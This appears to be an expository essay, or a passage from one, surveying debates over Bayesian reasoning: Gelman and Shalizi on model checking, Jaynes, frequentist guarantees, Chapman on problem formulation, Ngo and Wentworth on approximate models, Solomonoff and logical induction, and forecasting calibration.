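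The problem is that a flat prior gives huge effects as much credence as small ones, so nothing pulls the estimate towards zero. If the prior is instead a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior centres on 0.5 and the probability of a positive effect falls to 76%, or odds of about 3 to 1. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, the probability is 67%, or odds of 2 to 1.

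One of Gelman's readers, Richard, defended the original odds. He calculated that any prior that is fairly flat between about −2 and 4 gives roughly the same answer, and argued that such a prior is sometimes right. In his example, someone measuring an inch-long object with a micrometer has no prior opinion about thousandths of an inch, so a reading one standard error above an inch justifies odds of 5 to 1. Gelman answered that in the studies he usually sees, a prior that flat assumes a high chance of very large effects, and that people who would refuse the bet must know something they have left out of the model. The two positions are compatible, because Richard was thinking of a precise instrument and Gelman of noisy studies of small effects.

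Another reader objected that if an answer is clearly bad, the analyst hasn't used all the available information. Gelman replied "Exactly", and said he was criticising Bayesian methods as people use them, not "ideal Bayesian methods". The criticism wouldn't apply to Jaynes's robot, which may not ignore relevant evidence, but it would apply to a person who uses a flat prior as a safe default. Jaynes's symmetry argument does recommend a flat prior for a quantity whose location is completely unknown. Gelman doesn't think analysts can simply ask experts for a better prior, either. His slides *routine priors* warn that experts are bad at assessing uncertainty and may be biased.

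### Checking a model without a rival

A Bayesian model includes both a prior and assumptions about how the data arise, and either can be wrong. Gelman and Shalizi argue that in social science the assumptions about how data arise are always false to some degree. Bayes' rule cannot reveal this by itself, because it only shifts credence among the models being considered.

Suppose the list has two models of a coin. In one it lands heads 30% of the time, in the other 60%, and 100 tosses produce 90 heads. The 60% model ends up with a posterior extremely close to 1, yet a coin with a 60% chance of heads would give 90 or more heads in fewer than one in ten billion such trials. The posterior shows that the 60% model is better than the 30% model, but not whether either is any good. More data won't help, because the posterior settles on whichever listed models are closest to the true distribution, however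 far away they are. Gelman and Shalizi add that including an extra entry for "none of the above" doesn't easily solve the problem, because nobody knows how probable the data are under it.

Their remedy is model checking, usually by a posterior predictive check. For example, another coin might land heads ten times in a row and then tails ten times in a row. The model assumes that the tosses are independent and that the chance of heads never changes.

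1. Fit the model. If every chance of heads from 0 to 1 starts with equal credence, the posterior centres on 0.5 and lies mostly between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. Draw a chance of heads at random from the posterior and use it to simulate 20 tosses.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, to see what sort of data the fitted model produces.
4. Choose a feature of the data that would expose a suspected fault. Here it could be the number of switches between heads and tails.
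5. Compare the real data with the simulations. The real sequence has one switch. The simulated ones average about nine, and only about 1 in 1,900 has one or none.

The assumption of independent, unchanging tosses is very doubtful, even though the analyst had listed no rival model. Counting heads would not have revealed the problem, because ten heads in 20 is typical of the simulations. For this reason Gelman and Shalizi follow the philosopher Deborah Mayo in asking how "severe" a test is, meaning how likely it was to detect a fault if there was one. In practice they prefer graphs to a single number, because a graph can also suggest what to change.

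Gelman and his colleagues used graphs in this way in a study of income and voting in American states. Their first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed income had the same effect everywhere. When they plotted survey responses against the fitted curves, the model plainly didn't fit. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states like Mississippi than in rich ones like Connecticut. After the 2008 election the second model failed too, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

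In an earlier study, Gelman and a co-author assumed that redrawing electoral districts shifts the advantage between the parties by a constant amount. A graph changed their main conclusion by showing that the largest effect of redistricting was to reduce partisan bias, whichever party the bias had favoured.

A strict Bayesian can reply, as Mark Schervish did in a 1995 textbook, that anyone willing to consider other models should have put them in the prior. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list every distribution that might be correct, or assign sensible credences to them all even if they could. Working statisticians therefore need something else, though this does not refute the ideal. Some statisticians doubt that posterior predictive checks are powerful enough to catch many errors, and prefer other versions of the check, but they also want to be able to reject a Bayesian model without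 first naming a better one.

Since the check tests the whole fitted model, it also tests the prior. Gelman and Shalizi therefore treat the prior as one more assumption, chosen partly to keep estimates stable, rather than as a record of anyone's beliefs. Most statisticians don't believe that any of their models is exactly true, so their actual credence that the list contains a true model would be 0, although the mathematics sets it at 1. Gelman still spoke of the prior as a model in December 2025, when the title of his post in *The Future of Statistical Modeling* described what others call "prior-data conflict" as a conflict between a "prior model" and a "data model" (Gelman 2025).

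### What Gelman took from Jaynes

Gelman credits Jaynes with much of this. In his 2009 comment, Gelman described an "epiphany", stimulated by Jaynes's writings, that the most important result of an inference is sometimes the rejection of the model behind it. He and Shalizi name Jaynes as a direct influence on their view of model checking, but they credit the statisticians George Box and Donald Rubin with developing the checks. In *popper and jaynes* (2013), Gelman added that Jaynes was "no guru" but that his combination of building models and checking them was important. In *Gelman’s response to my comment on Jaynes* (2013), he was careful to call it "what I took away from Jaynes's presentation".

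Jaynes's own text supports that reading. In 1968 he wrote that maximum entropy is most useful where its predictions fail, because a persistent failure means that some constraint is missing. His example was the method of the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, which amounted to maximising entropy for a given average energy. By 1900 physicists knew that this method gave wrong values for heat capacities, among other things. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, which became a central idea of quantum theory.

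Gelman and Shalizi disagree with Jaynes about the unique prior and about his claim that Bayesian inference is the logic of induction. Blais, who had defended Jaynes against Chapman, thinks the disagreement comes mostly from working on different subjects. *Jaynes vs Gelman* compares Gelman's problems with those of the astrophysicist Tom Loredo. When Loredo looks for a weak signal, theory tells him what form the signal and the background should take, the prior has a reasonable justification, and he can often measure the parameters independently. Social scientists have none of these advantages, so they have to work out a model's consequences and compare them with observations. Blais concludes that Jaynes and Gelman are "not really in disagreement".

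This explains well why a physicist might trust a prior that a political scientist would not. It explains model checking less well, since Jaynes's best example of an informative failure comes from physics. Blais also argues that only probability theory is optimal, because any method that contradicts it must violate one of Jaynes's requirements. But an analyst can meet all of those requirements and still consider only bad models.

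### Guarantees that need no prior

Some LessWrong members think it is better to ask how well a method performs, whatever its user believes. In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a dialogue on the site, Adrià argues that frequentism is "much more correct than orthodox Jaynesian Bayesianism". A frequentist takes a procedure that someone can actually run and asks what can be proved about its results. Adrià cites Jacob Steinhardt's argument that bandit algorithms, which choose among several options while learning which one gives the most reward, are a frequentist achievement.

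Learning theorists have proved guarantees that hold for every possible set of data. One of the simplest concerns 16 forecasters who each give a probability of rain every day. A player combines them, starting with a weight of 1/16 on each. After each day the player multiplies every forecaster's weight by the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The probability that the combined forecast gives to the whole record of weather is the average of the probabilities that the 16 forecasters gave to it. An average of 16 such numbers is at least 1/16 of the largest, so

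combined probability ≥ (best forecaster's probability) / 16.

If forecasts are scored by the base-2 logarithm of this probability, the player finishes at most log₂ 16 = 4 points behind the best forecaster. The limit is the same for any number of days, even if an enemy chose the weather, and the player needs no opinion about which forecaster is good.

The player's procedure is Bayes' rule, with the starting weights in place of a prior. The guarantee therefore justifies Bayes' rule rather than a rival method, but it does so without treating the weights as beliefs. Gelman and Shalizi point out that all results of this kind compare forecasts on past data and guarantee nothing about the future. If all 16 forecasters are bad, the player is sure only of doing nearly as well as the best of them.

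A Bayesian commenter on the dialogue answered with theorems by the statistician Abraham Wald. A method is admissible if no other method does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. Wald showed that, apart from complications with infinities, the admissible methods are the ones that are Bayesian for some prior. So a frequentist with an admissible method is acting as if they had a prior. The theorems don't determine which prior to use, however, and Adrià conceded that frequentism has a matching weakness, since different methods do better in different situations and frequentist theory "mostly just gives up" on choosing between them.

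His opponent, Daniel, complained that frequentism had given scientists p-values and confidence intervals, which they routinely misread as the Bayesian probabilities they wanted. Adrià argued that in machine learning, Bayesian methods usually need far more computation for the same or worse results. In the comments, the statistician Radford Neal agreed that this was true of large image and language models, but attributed their success to trial and error, not to any statistical theory. He said some Bayesian methods work better than the alternatives on many small and medium-sized problems.

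Neal's account of good Bayesian practice is close to Gelman's. He chooses a model and a prior, computes the posterior, and revises the model or prior if the results don't make sense. Testing predictions on data held back from the fitting is unnecessary in Bayesian theory, he wrote, but wise "given human fallibility". His example of a prior that needed revising was a common one for the connection strengths in very wide neural networks. Mathematically, this prior prevents the networks from learning hidden features of their input, which many people had hoped they would do. Neal kept the Bayesian method and changed the prior to one that allows some very strong connections.

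## Does the Bayesian ideal help when the hypotheses are not known?

Model checking can expose a bad model, but someone still has to think of a better one. Chapman regards this as the larger part of reasoning. In another 2013 post on Meaningness, he pointed out that anyone using Bayes' rule must first decide what the hypotheses are, what counts as evidence and how to recognise it. Bayes' rule takes these choices as given. He called the rest "just arithmetic" and wrote that finding a good formulation is "often most of the work" of solving a problem.

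Chapman argues that there are far too many hypotheses for a reasoner to consider them all. Someone could blame manic depression entirely on any single grain of sand in the universe, and each grain would be a separate hypothesis. Nobody tests these hypotheses one by one, or even thinks of them, because people know enough about sand and illness to ignore them all. Researchers also need suitable terms. "Sadness" probably lumps several different things together, while a list of every neuron's voltage makes billions of irrelevant distinctions. Chapman thinks that a set of terms is more or less useful rather than true or false, and that researchers have to keep revising it as they work on the problem.

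Chapman's evidence comes from his master's thesis in AI, which studied how a robot can plan its actions. In the standard example, the robot has to stack a red block on a green one and the green one on a blue one, moving one block at a time. If it starts by putting red on green, it gets stuck. Dozens of researchers had written complicated planning programs that didn't always work. After a year of false starts, Chapman found a simple method and proved that it always worked. The key was to restate the problem in a kind of logic he happened to have studied. During that year he had been very uncertain whether a solution existed and which approach would lead to it, but he considered these questions "way too amorphous" for probabilities.

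A Bayesian might say that he was weighing the approaches unconsciously. Chapman compares this to explaining the Big Bang by saying God did it. The comparison is fair, because an unobserved calculation could explain any success. Still, this is one researcher's memory of his own thinking. He didn't try writing down credences for his approaches, so we can't conclude from his story that they would have been useless.

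### Green cheese on the moon

A problem can also look well formulated but leave out something important. In *The probability of green cheese*, on Meaningness, Chapman imagines an astronomer who hears from a colleague about a strange explosion in a small lunar crater. She points her telescope at it. A spectrometer measures how much light the crater reflects at each wavelength, and software compares the result with a large database of known materials and reports "green cheese, with probability 0.9837".

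The astronomer rightly doesn't believe it. She thinks a cleaner may have dropped a sandwich crumb onto a lens. Then she remembers that it is April Fools' Day, so her team may have altered the software and enlisted the colleague. Next she recalls a radio interview in which a spokesperson for the Chinese space agency promised Western scientists a "special surprise", and she wonders whether someone really has scattered cheese over the crater. Her beliefs change each time, although the telescope has made no new measurement.

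The figure of 0.9837 is valid only in what Savage called a small world, a simplified problem that lists every possible outcome. Here the list contains materials that might be in the crater, but no crumbs or pranks.

Bayes' rule can deal with a prank once the astronomer has thought of it. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary moon rock produces a report of green cheese once in a million readings, that a prank always produces one, and that her prior for a prank is 1 in 10,000. Her prior for ordinary rock is close to 1, so after the report the odds of a prank against rock are

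(1/10,000 × 1) / (1 × 1/1,000,000) = 100 to 1.

If her prior for real cheese in the crater is one in a billion, a prank also remains 100,000 times as probable as cheese.

Jaynes discussed a similar case in his book. An inspector is trying to tell whether a machine makes one defective widget in three or one in six. The inspector also assigns a credence of one in a million to a third hypothesis, that the machine has broken and 99% of its widgets are defective. In normal use this hypothesis makes no difference, but after eleven defective widgets in a row, it is more probable than either of the others.

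This works because Jaynes had thought of the broken machine and stated what it would produce. Chapman considers adding an entry for "something else happens", but objects that it would amount to a model of the rest of the universe. He gives the example of someone estimating their chance of failing to cross a river in a rowboat. They might allow 0.01 for a missing oar and 0.001 for a broken arm, then go on to electric eels and an invasion from space, and the list would never end. Someone who rows across every week can count the failures instead. Chapman accepts that such estimates may be good enough, but scientists often work where nobody has that experience. Savage himself wrote that choosing a small world "may be a matter of judgement and experience", for which nobody could state complete rules.

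### Models that are nearly true

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the AI researcher Ngo (2024) objects to the assumption that every hypothesis is either true or false. He argues that scientists reason with models, and that even their best models are only approximately true. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so it can't be exactly right. It is still closer to the truth than Newton's mechanics, which is much closer than Aristotle's. If a credence measures how likely a theory is to be exactly true, all three theories should get a credence near 0, and their credences won't show which is closer to the truth.

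Ngo also thinks the Bayesian way of measuring evidence gives a misleading picture of research. Bayesians count evidence in bits, where one bit rules out half the possibilities. This makes sense for guessing a stranger's name. But if everyone with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit towards a theory of quantum gravity, physicists would have found the theory many times over, since a thousand bits can pick out one possibility from about 10³⁰¹. Ngo thinks they haven't found it because almost all the work of science is in constructing models. A Bayesian could answer that physicists' results overlap, so their bits can't simply be added together. That may be right, but it doesn't explain where a candidate theory comes from.

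Ngo therefore sees Bayesianism as a special case that applies when someone has already built all the relevant models, exactly one of them is completely true, and the only task left is to choose between them.

Wentworth, who had also answered Chapman's argument about predicate logic, replied in the comments that a Bayesian can treat vague meaning as a hidden variable. Their example was a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. Ngo asked whether this would be true if people had genetically engineered themselves into another species or uploaded their minds to computers. The friend had never considered these possibilities, so Ngo thought there was no fact about whether the statement included them. Wentworth proposed a variable S for what the sentence means. A listener has credences about S and updates them on the context and on anything else the friend says. Even a listener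 who knows the physical state of the whole world can remain uncertain about S.

Wentworth's precedent for this uncertainty, which nothing could ever resolve, was temperature in a simple model of a gas, where the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary. Even someone who knows every velocity can only estimate the temperature from them. With 200 particles moving along a line, for example, the estimate is uncertain by about 10%.

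Ngo later answered that vagueness and uncertainty are different things, because only uncertainty follows the laws of probability. Suppose Wentworth gives "the Earth is a sphere" a credence of at least 0.8, to allow for vagueness about what counts as a sphere. Every point on a sphere's surface is by definition equally far from its centre, so he must also give at least 0.8 to "every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre", which is clearly false.

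The example is weak because the meaning of "sphere" changes partway through. The definition is of a perfect sphere, and nobody should give a credence of 0.8 to the Earth being one. Wentworth had already suggested a better way to treat approximate statements, which is to ask how large the error is. "Every point on the Earth's surface is within 0.5% of 6,371 km from its centre" is true. But someone has to decide that 0.5% is a sensible tolerance, and that depends on what the model is for. As Ngo notes, a spherical Earth is a useful model for astronomy but a terrible one for deciding where to ski.

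Neither Ngo nor Wentworth claims to have a theory of how people build models. Ngo admits that he can't define degrees of truth, and he came to regret opening with them because he finds most formal accounts of them "pretty useless". Wentworth agreed that reasoners should think in large models and that Bayesianism by itself "says little-to-nothing" about how to solve Ngo's problems, and denied only that it gets in the way.

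### A law that gives no directions

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can carry out the ideal calculation, but he doesn't think this counts against the ideal. *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (Yudkowsky, 2018) responded to a Twitter exchange in which Chapman described rationality as a bag of tricks for different situations. Chapman had suggested that the real disagreement might be over whether it is good to have a standard that nobody can meet, even in principle.

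Yudkowsky compares Bayes' rule to the triangle inequality, the fact that going straight from A to C is never longer than going through B. This holds in every ordinary maze, whether or not the walker knows which turn leads straight to C. A walker without a map may do best to keep one hand on the left wall, which works if connected walls join the entrance to the exit. They should not leave the wall even for a turn on the shortest path, because they might then circle a detached block of walls forever. Knowing that a shortest path still exists, the walker can see that a better method is possible, and someone might be inspired to write a mapping app.

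The corresponding law about evidence is that no other way of updating has a higher expected score. Suppose Bayes' rule gives rain a probability of 0.8, and forecasters score the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The expected score for reporting 0.8 is

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72.

Reporting 0.95 has an expected score of −0.92, and reporting 0.5 has one of −1. Nothing beats 0.8.

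But this expectation is calculated using 0.8, which depends on the prior and the list of hypotheses. Similarly, 0.9837 is the best possible report about the crater if the software's assumptions are right. The law holds there, but it doesn't protect the astronomer from a prank. The comparison with mazes is misleading here, because a surveyor can measure a path without knowing anything about the walker's beliefs.

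*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a LessWrong post, similarly objects that every Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, "even the horrifically wrong ones". It argues that an ideal reasoner's answers should approach the truth as data accumulate, and that its 95% intervals should contain the truth about 95% of the time. Some frequentist methods guarantee the second property under very weak assumptions. A Bayesian with a badly chosen prior may lack both, especially when the unknown is as complicated as an entire curve or a physical law.

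### The reasoner who leaves nothing out

Yudkowsky can reply that an ideal reasoner would not have a bad list of hypotheses, because it would consider every possible one. The best-known design for such a reasoner is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that make predictions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight. Bayes' rule then adjusts the weights.

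As with the 16 rain forecasters, the combined forecast is guaranteed to finish at most about n points behind any program of n bits. But no computer can do the calculation exactly. There are infinitely many programs, some run forever without producing a prediction, and no algorithm can identify all of those.

Ngo (2020), in *Against strong bayesianism*, argues that a reasoner of this kind is no longer an idealised version of a thinker. He compares it to Blockhead, an imaginary machine devised by the philosopher Ned Block, which is just a gigantic lookup table. If the table contained the best action for every sequence of events in the next million years, Blockhead would behave perfectly, but nobody could learn how to think by studying it, because it only looks up answers. Solomonoff induction simulates every possible universe and compares each one with the evidence. Ngo thinks that this is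 also a different activity from thinking, even if the results would be the same with infinite computing power.

Ngo also wrote a dialogue in which Alice tries to imitate an ideal Bayesian. She refuses to update on old evidence, since an ideal Bayesian would already have taken it into account. She worries about evil demons, wants to calculate her credences to as many digits as possible, and sees no reason to test her ideas by making predictions in advance. Bob, who recommended Bayesianism to her, tells her each time to use common sense. Ngo concedes that Alice may seem deliberately obtuse. But Bob is using his intuition to choose which parts of the ideal to copy, and the ideal then gets the credit. Ngo accepts that it is useful to think of degrees of belief as probabilities and to start from base rates, but he would justify each habit separately, without appealing to what an infinite reasoner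 would do.

Two commenters defended the ideal as a source of such habits. One compared it to the Carnot engine, a theoretical engine that no real engine can outperform. Writing its equations on a car won't make the car more efficient, but a good designer still knows them. The other had worked on a large company's spelling and grammar checker, and noticed that under years of patches its formula multiplied a prior by the strength of the evidence. Two exponents in the formula had different values for no good reason. The engineers had set them by fitting the data, and some of the test data had also been used for training. Fixing this improved the checker considerably.

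Here someone used the ideal to find a real fault, which is more than a reader of Ngo's dialogue would expect. But the checker was comparing possible corrections, so its hypotheses were already known and nobody had to invent a new kind of explanation.

### Consequences that nobody has noticed

The blogger nostalgebraist, whose definition of strong Bayesianism Ngo borrowed, objected in 2017 that the theorems in favour of Bayes assume a reasoner who already has a complete set of hypotheses and knows how they are logically related. Real reasoners have to spend time and memory finding these things out, and nostalgebraist argued that replacing their problem with one the theorems cover does not solve it.

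The theorems assume, among other things, logical omniscience, the requirement that a reasoner already know every logical consequence of its beliefs. For example, arithmetic determines whether a given 500-digit number is prime, so a coherent reasoner must give "this number is prime" a credence of either 0 or 1. A person who hasn't done the calculation might sensibly say 1 in 1,150, roughly the share of 500-digit numbers that are prime, but that answer is incoherent by the Bayesian standard.

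The same problem occurs with ordinary predictions. Someone might give 98% to "California will be a US state in 2100" and, when asked separately, 98% to "the US will exist in 2100". The first statement implies the second, and the US could also survive without California, so the second probability should be higher. People know too many such connections to write them all down. They can correct each inconsistency they notice, but can expect to find more.

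A commenter replied that these corrections are just Bayesian updates. The reasoner first treats the two statements as independent, then removes the impossible case in which California belongs to a US that doesn't exist, and rescales the remaining probabilities. The probability of the California statement becomes 97.96%, and that of the US statement 99.96%. Then nostalgebraist wrote a program to try the method on longer chains of statements. With ten statements that each start at 70% and each imply the next, the last rises to 99.988%. If they all start at 50%, it rises to 10/11, or about 91%. The reasoner can therefore become nearly certain of something without any new evidence about the world, just by thinking of statements that imply it. The commenter answered that a reasoner should allow for how it came across those statements, but admitted that this made the model too complicated for a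 quick calculation.

This is a bigger problem for strong Bayesianism than the fact that nobody can do the full calculation. A walker who takes 110 metres to get through a maze has done better than one who takes 120, even if the shortest path is 100. Coherence theorems alone don't give us a similar way to rank two people who are both incoherent. *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian* describes coherence as "a very brittle thing", which a reasoner either has or lacks. The law can still help people find errors. Another commenter pointed out that people who expect the next piece of evidence, on average, to make them more confident have a mistake somewhere in their beliefs. But that commenter also agreed that Bayesianism is "not a complete epistemology".

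Scott Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical induction in 2016 for reasoners who don't know all the consequences of their beliefs. It works like a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays a dollar if the sentence turns out to be true, and the price of the share is the credence. Programs trade the shares, and the method sets prices so that no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If prices persistently failed to reflect how rare prime numbers are, a program could exploit the error, so prices come to reflect such patterns, often long before anyone has a proof.

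*Radical Probabilism* notes that the credences in logical induction only approximately follow the laws of probability at any given time. Logical induction therefore gives up part of the Bayesian ideal to accommodate limited reasoners. Unlike Solomonoff induction, it can run on a real computer, but the known procedure is far too slow to be practical. Its guarantees also don't specify how long a user must wait for good credences, and it requires sentences to be stated in a formal language. Both nostalgebraist and Ngo doubted that it answers their objections, though Ngo was less sure of this than of his case against Solomonoff induction.

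### What forecasters' track records can support

Numerical credences can still be useful to people who fall far short of the ideal. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Karnofsky draws on forecasting to argue for them. To find a credence, he imagines a ticket that pays $100 if fully self-driving cars are commercially available by 2030. He would never pay $80 for it or sell it for $20, so his credence is between 20% and 80%, and research can narrow the range.

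Forecasters can then check their probabilities against outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Karnofsky reports that most people start out wildly overconfident but can become calibrated fairly quickly with training. He also cites Alexander, Chapman's opponent in 2013, who publishes predictions every year and whose calibration Karnofsky finds impressive. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Karnofsky thinks many of Alexander's forecasts are also far from obvious, but he calls this an informal judgement, and Alexander chooses his own questions.

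A good forecasting record answers part of Chapman's complaint about the rowboat. If a forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, they must be making roughly the right allowance for causes they never listed. Their numbers are informative even if they didn't use Bayes' rule to reach them.

The objection about formulating problems remains, because whoever wrote the question had already formulated the problem. "Will fully self-driving cars be commercially available by 2030?" has two answers that together cover every possible future, including those nobody has imagined. Scientists often have no such list of answers. In 1900, a good forecaster might have given an accurate probability that someone would explain the puzzling heat capacities within ten years without getting any closer to the idea that energy comes in discrete levels.

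Ngo applies this to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that nobody should be very confident about it, because nobody has a sophisticated model of it. He also argues that the rationalist idea that "strong evidence is common" encourages overconfidence.
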